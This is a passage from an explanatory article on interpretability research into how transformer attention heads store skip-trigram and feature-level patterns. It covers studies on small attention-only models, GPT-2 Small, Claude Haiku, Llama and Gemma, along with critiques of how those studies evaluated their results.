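where W_QK belongs to the second-layer head, W_OV belongs to the first-layer head, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is higher if the second-layer head reads from the directions that the first-layer head writes to. Between the two groups of multigram heads, the scores fell during the n-gram stage and then rose during the induction stage. For any one first-layer head, its scores with all the second-layer multigram heads rose almost in step. Meanwhile, composition between first-layer multigram heads and induction heads began to fall.

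The researchers call this cooperation between the two layers the multigram circuit. They believe nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

Path patching is stronger evidence than a composition score because it measures an effect on predictions, while the score shows only that the weights are aligned. But the path patching covered only one second-layer head and one kind of pattern, brackets. It also averaged all the first-layer multigram heads at once, so it can't show how much 0:7 contributed. The composition scores alone can't settle whether 1:4 needs the first layer for "prevent … from". The bracket experiment therefore supports only part of what the name "multigram circuit" covers.

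### Other training runs and later studies

Each of the three additional training runs produced a head that attends to the current token, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head. The other heads seemed to be multigram heads. Sorting the new heads into groups based on the first model's coefficient curves mostly worked, though a few ended up in the wrong group. The broad types therefore recur across runs, but the curves can't show whether each model has a head that specialises in abbreviations or verb phrases, because they don't reveal which phrases a head stores.

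Several of the same researchers, at an organization called Timaeus, have since studied these four models using a different measure, called a susceptibility (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Structural Inference*). It describes how the probability of a particular predicted token changes when random changes to a head's weights raise the model's overall loss. The head normally supports the prediction if the token tends to become less likely, and opposes it if the token tends to become more likely.

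Susceptibilities calculated for many predictions showed the main ways in which the heads differed. In all four models, one of these differences was between the induction circuit and the multigram heads. The induction circuit supported repeated sequences, while the multigram heads tended to oppose them and to support word endings.

A weaker difference was related to closing brackets. In the original model it grouped 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, the three heads that the ablations had linked to bracket-like patterns. This supports the ablation results using a method that doesn't remove heads, but the difference accounted for only 0.73% of the variation in the first layer and 0.11% in the second. The group also included 1:4, whose role there is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that patterns like the slashes in web addresses might act as a kind of bracket. They had no separate category for skip n-grams,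 so their results provide little evidence about the verb phrases.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found that the model responds differently to a space depending on how many spaces come before it, which suggests that it counts them. The head-by-head study had missed this ability. It doesn't seem to belong to a small group of heads, so a method that assigns patterns to individual heads could easily overlook it. They also found that the overall organization was very similar in all four models, although different heads did the same job in each.

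Models can also get bracket patterns right for the wrong reason. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses. They left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each kind in the wrong order, so a model could succeed either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Most models learned to count. When the researchers added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses, all 100 new models learned to count. The test with nested and unnested sentences shows that 1:5 uses more information when brackets are nested, but finding out whether it follows the nesting would take a similar test with misleading counts.

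The same paper shows how to test what a circuit depends on during training. Wang and Murfet retrained the 3-million-parameter model while ignoring the tokens most closely associated with induction, and induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Giving these tokens four times their usual weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three of them instead of one or two. Ignoring the tokens associated with *more … th → an* or *prevent … from* could show whether a head learns other patterns when its usual ones are missing.

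Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, which has feed-forward layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They grouped 780,000 predictions by how the model's heads responded and found 510 interpretable clusters. Two of these contain abbreviations with full stops, such as "U.S.", the kind of pattern that 1:3 handles in the smaller model. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A cluster shows that the model treats certain predictions alike, but it doesn't identify a head that stores the pattern or show that the pattern has the form A…B→C.

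## Skip trigrams in GPT-2 and larger models

In a model with many layers, most attention heads read positions where earlier layers have already added information to the token, perhaps about the topic, the grammar or a name that came up before. A skip trigram can then link categories instead of single tokens. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* illustrates this with the pattern *[Canadian city] … speaks → English*, which would cover Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary with one entry.

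Sometimes the source token itself hardly matters. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and added information about Zambia at "a", which the later head responded to. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell from 87% to 8%. The head seems to detect places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences that assigned five cities to one country, one of them wrongly, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. The notation A…B→C would give the source token in the Zambian text as "a" and leave out the information about Zambia stored there.

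### From tokens to features

To write such patterns down, researchers need a list of the things that a position can represent. They usually get one from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + f₃(x) d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and f(x) is its activation. At any one position, most features have an activation of zero. The researchers name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active.

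Features can take the place of tokens in both of a head's tables. For a source feature k, a current feature q and a feature u of the head's output, Friedman and colleagues calculate

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k, u) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

These play the same roles as a QK entry and an OV entry do for tokens. The head's attention score between two positions is a sum over all pairs of features active there, with each pair's score multiplied by both activations.

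In a July 2025 update from Anthropic, Chris Olah describes the familiar types of attention head in terms of features. For a feature X, say(X) is the feature that makes the model produce X, and prev(X) is the feature indicating that X was at the previous token. A copying head's OV circuit turns X into say(X), and a previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X). An induction head also copies, but its QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one. The skip trigram *keep … in → mind* instead links two unrelated features, "keep" and say(mind).

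### Extracting rules from GPT-2 Small

Friedman and colleagues wanted to list a head's patterns automatically. They applied the following method to all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small:

1. Take the input features from an existing autoencoder, which has 24,576 features for the residual stream.
2. Train a new autoencoder on the head's output, with 2,048 features. The training data was 2 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 64 tokens.
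3. For a given output feature, find the 100 source features with the highest value scores.
4. For each of these, find the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs out of about 604 million.
5. Rank these pairs and keep the best ones.
6. Predict that the output feature is active if any pair on the list is present, with the current feature at the current token and the source feature there or anywhere earlier.

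They tried two ways of ranking the pairs. The simpler one multiplies a pair's value score by its attention score, so it needs only the weights. The other multiplies each pair's attention score by a number m, which is normally 1, and calculates how much the output feature's activation would change if m changed slightly. It averages this gradient over a small set of texts, so a pair that never occurs in them scores zero.

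In the first layer, the input features correspond to single tokens or positions, which makes the rules easy to read. One output feature there is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". These are some of its highest-scoring pairs, with the product that the simpler ranking uses:

| Source feature | Value score | Current feature | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
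| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

The first pair, *If … then*, accounts for most of what the feature does. The weights also contain entries with no obvious purpose, like the pair of "Both" and "én". Two other entries for "Both" seem to refer to positions 69 and 81, which don't exist in a 64-token sequence.

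Another first-layer feature, active in passages about cars, takes a longer list of token pairs to describe. Its source tokens include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its current tokens include "sober", "cruise" and "seat". The list is still easy to understand because any one pair is enough to activate the feature.

However, these rules lack the last part of a skip trigram, because Friedman and colleagues didn't work out which tokens each output feature makes more likely. Their method shows that the head responds to "If … then", but not what it predicts after "then".

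Later layers are harder to describe because their input features don't correspond to single tokens. In an attention-only model, replacing each input feature with the rules that activate it would produce longer patterns such as a…b…c→d. GPT-2 also has feed-forward layers, so a description that ignores them would only be approximate.

### How well the rules fit

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen output features per head, or 14,400 in total. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number in which it was inactive. The rules had to predict whether the feature was active at one position in each text. The paper's main text and appendix give different totals for the texts collected, but both leave about 50 of each kind for the final test.

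They used three measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the rules' positive predictions that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of active cases that the rules find.
- **F1** combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, suppose the rules predict that a feature is active in 60 texts, and it is actually active in 45 of them. If the feature is active in 50 texts in total, the precision is 75%, the recall is 90% and the F1 is 82%.

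About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Choosing pairs by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in higher layers generally had lower F1 scores and needed more rules.

The test is fairly easy, so this result is less impressive than it may sound. A rule that always predicts "active" would get an F1 of 67%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The active texts were the strongest examples of each feature, while the inactive ones were random. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts rarely resemble the active ones closely enough to show that a rule is too broad.

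Because the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive cases, it can also overstate the rules' precision on ordinary text. Rules that fire in 90% of active cases and 10% of inactive ones would have 90% precision in this test. But if the feature is active at only one position in 1,000 in ordinary text, their precision there would be below 1%, because nearly all the positions where they fire would be inactive.

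The test also left out rare features, since a feature had to be active in at least 100 of 50,000 sequences (150 according to the appendix). A feature for a rare pattern like *Israel … K → nes* might not qualify.

The rules may fit worse in higher layers partly because the features there are more abstract. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined by hand the features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's heads. In the middle layers they found increasingly complex groups, such as families of related verbs. The last layer mostly had features for grammatical adjustments and some that complete common word pairs. If the rules also fit poorly there, abstraction can't be the only reason.

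The rules also rest on assumptions that may fail more often in deeper layers. Each rule uses a single feature at each position, but an attention score is a sum over many pairs of features. For example, a head might attend from "then" to "If" only when "If" is nearby, because a second pair of features, which encodes position, lowers the score at long distances. The rule *If … then* would still fire at any distance.

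Friedman and colleagues also assume that the feature that attracts attention is the one that affects the output. This isn't true of a head that always attends to the previous token and detects whether it is an adjective, because the token attracts attention by its position but affects the output through its meaning.

### Absence rules

Some features are active only if a certain token is missing. One first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small responds to "com" at the end of a web address, with "://" as the source token. It is active in an address at cnbc.com but not in one at twitter.com. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and they call "twitter" a distractor. The scores show how it works:

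| Source feature | Value score | Attention score from "com" |
|---|---|---|
| `://` | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

"Twitter" gets more attention than "://" but contributes almost nothing to the feature. Suppose the activations turn the two attention scores into 7.9 and 9.7, and ignore all other tokens. The softmax then gives "twitter" 86% of the attention, and the total contribution falls from 0.119 to

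0.14 × 0.119 − 0.86 × 0.007 ≈ 0.011

If the value score of "twitter" were zero, the total would still fall to 0.017, so most of the suppression comes from competition for attention rather than from the negative value score.

An absence rule is easy to miss when someone interprets a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Those texts would contain many web addresses, and a reader probably wouldn't notice that none were from Twitter.

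To find out how common these rules are, Friedman and colleagues took the top pair for each output feature. They then searched for any other source feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. The paper gives several figures, which count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| "over a fourth" and "over a third" | output features in the first layer that have a distractor |
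| "the majority" | output features across all layers that have a distractor |
| 5–25% | texts with a feature's top pair that also contain the distractor |

The appendix gives the share of features with a distractor for each layer. This share rises in higher layers, which explains how distractors can affect a minority of features in the first layer but a majority overall. The two first-layer figures are compatible because any share above a third is also above a fourth.

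A distractor in the weights may have little practical effect, because the search covers thousands of features and needs only one match. The last row of the table is therefore a better guide to how often absence rules matter. However, the search leaves out source features with a value score of zero, and these features can also draw attention away from the right token.

Texts with the distractor did activate the output feature less on average. To check that the distractor was the cause, Friedman and colleagues took texts containing the top pair for a first-layer feature and added one or more copies of the distractor token at the beginning. The feature's average activation fell with each added copy. All the averages on their plot lie between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, so the extra tokens weakened the features without switching them off. Adding unrelated tokens in the same way would show how much of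 the fall is specific to distractors.

### Counting rules

Other features depend on how often a token occurs. Friedman and colleagues show four texts that activate a feature of a first-layer head, each ending in "games":

| Times "games" occurs | Activation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.51 |

A head can count repeated source tokens if the start token has a high enough attention score, as in Nanda's example. A rule such as *games … games* would not distinguish two occurrences from four.

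Counting rules can also compare how often two tokens occur, as when a head estimates the depth of nested brackets.

Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting rules and didn't estimate how common they are. The four texts above differ in more than the number of times "games" occurs, so the effect of adding or removing one occurrence is still unclear.

### Explaining attention in one text

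Friedman and colleagues note that Ge and colleagues had already split attention scores into pairs of features in 2024, in case studies of particular behaviors. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified features that pass information between GPT-2's heads when the model predicts the right name in sentences about John and Mary. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced methods for finding the features that cause a head to attend to a token.

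Kamath and colleagues applied the same idea, which they call QK attribution, to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A second measure, head loading, shows how much each head contributes to the link between features at two different positions. Together, the two measures can explain why a head attended to a token and what the model did with the result.

Some of the resulting explanations look like skip trigrams between features. For example, the model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). The heads involved respond to features for opposites at the current position and features for adjectives at the source position. The pattern is roughly *[small] … [opposite] → [large]*. When the researchers weakened the "opposite" features in these heads' queries, the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead.

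Another example is how the model answers whether the color of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and add a feature for plausible statements. Others attend from "red" to "banana" because they don't fit, and add a feature for statements that clash. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No" by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries.

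This arrangement avoids bugs like "keep … in bay", because the heads that check for a match produce the same output for every match. Kamath and colleagues found that the model also uses these heads when it checks whether 18 + 5 is 23.

QK attributions also show why a rule with one pair of features can be too simple. In a text that mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reached "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". One contribution to the attention score came from matching "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary". Another came from features for the names of aunts and uncles, which were active at both positions. The two contributions were largely independent, and the head's attention depended on their sum.

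Kamath and colleagues' method explains one text at a time, while Friedman and colleagues wanted rules that hold for all texts. Luger and colleagues show that this difference can matter a lot. They re-examined a head that the earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer. None of the texts that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions, and it also helped to label the sentiment of a text and to identify the next speaker in a dialogue.

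In each case, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied information from it, but the features involved were completely different. A list of rules would have separate entries for answers, sentiments and speakers, and would not show what they have in common. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples.

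The informal LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* derives feature tables for all texts directly from the weights of a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Many of the highest attention scores link a feature to itself. For instance, one head tends to attend from legal terms to other legal terms, but not from computer code to legal terms.

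The OV tables were generally easier to interpret. One entry links scientific research to verbs for completed actions, which are common in scientific writing. Another reduces a feature for social equity when the text contains mathematical constants, perhaps because "equality" means something different in mathematics. These entries resemble the patterns that Neel Nanda expected heads to use to detect the type of text.

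Other entries made no sense to the author, such as a strong link from the word "little" to mathematical equations. A language model generated the feature labels, which were often poor. The calculation also left out the layer's feed-forward part and its position encoding. The calculation therefore shows that the tables contain some plausible patterns, but not how much the model uses them.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which queries and keys interact into parts with a few dimensions each, instead of relying on single pairs of features. Some of these parts match tokens by category. One such part could cover many of the separate entries in a feature table.

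### Skip trigrams in replacement layers

Another approach is to train a new attention layer that imitates the original but is easier to understand. Jermyn and colleagues trained one with many heads and a penalty on the complexity of each head's QK and OV circuits. If the original layer stored several independent skip trigrams, the penalty would favor giving each one its own rank-one head.

The researchers found heads in the new layer that implemented specific skip trigrams, and others that seemed to perform induction. But the results were messy, and they moved on to simpler experiments because the layer was difficult to train. They didn't report how many heads stored skip trigrams.

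In a later experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce heads' attention patterns as a sum of simple matches between queries and keys. About 1,000 matches provided nearly all the accuracy they reached, and adding more hardly helped. These matches were induction features, including some for surnames and for syllables in words that start with C or K. The reproduction was never very accurate, so this is only weak evidence that stored patterns have little influence on where heads attend. They suspect that simple matches can't describe attention well enough.

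He and colleagues trained replacement layers in which each head writes in only one direction, so each head resembles a set of rules with a single output feature. Some heads in Pythia-160M respond to "public static" in Java code or to Apple and its products, and one predicts "Four" or "Five". An automated method produced these descriptions, which don't show whether a head uses a pattern with a gap.

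In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found heads whose source is a class of numbers. When the model reads "36+62=", three of them attend to the first number:

- The first responds to numbers from 27 to 43.
- The second responds to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6.
- The third responds to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 fits all three broad patterns, so together they can identify a single number. The same heads can help identify many other numbers, while a list of skip trigrams between tokens would need a separate entry for each one.

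Heads with a single output direction can make induction look more like stored patterns than it is. He and colleagues describe one such head that performs induction only for last names and another that does so only for "ve". Luger and colleagues point out that methods of this kind split copying into many separate units. Someone reading a list of these heads could conclude that the model had memorized each case, even if the original head copies any token.

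### The missing measurement

No published study seems to measure what share of GPT-2's or a current language model's predictions depends on skip trigrams. Friedman and colleagues' test comes close for GPT-2 Small, but it measures whether rules predict the activity of a feature inside one head, not how much that feature changes the next token's probability.

Luger and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, and they write that nobody yet knows how to break a whole attention layer into understandable parts. The model is also much older and smaller than today's strongest ones.

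Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, went further by putting simple descriptions back into the model. They had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real weights:

overlap = (sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position) / (sum of the larger)

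With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69% in GPT-2 Small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. Replacing the weights of a quarter of the heads with the programs' weights, starting with the heads that the programs matched best, increased perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

However, a program can score highly without capturing the interesting part of a head's attention. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the start token and 20% on "keep". A program that always attends to the start token gets an overlap of 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%, although it misses "keep". Programs of this kind were the best fit for many of GPT-2's heads. In TinyLlama, removing the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs, so these heads contributed little.

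The programs also replace only the attention weights. The heads still use their own value and output matrices, which act on everything that earlier layers have added at the source position. Even a program that reproduced the attention weights perfectly would therefore not describe how the attended token affects the prediction. Since the programs can use any rule that Python can express, including grammatical analysis, their success wouldn't show that the heads apply skip trigrams.
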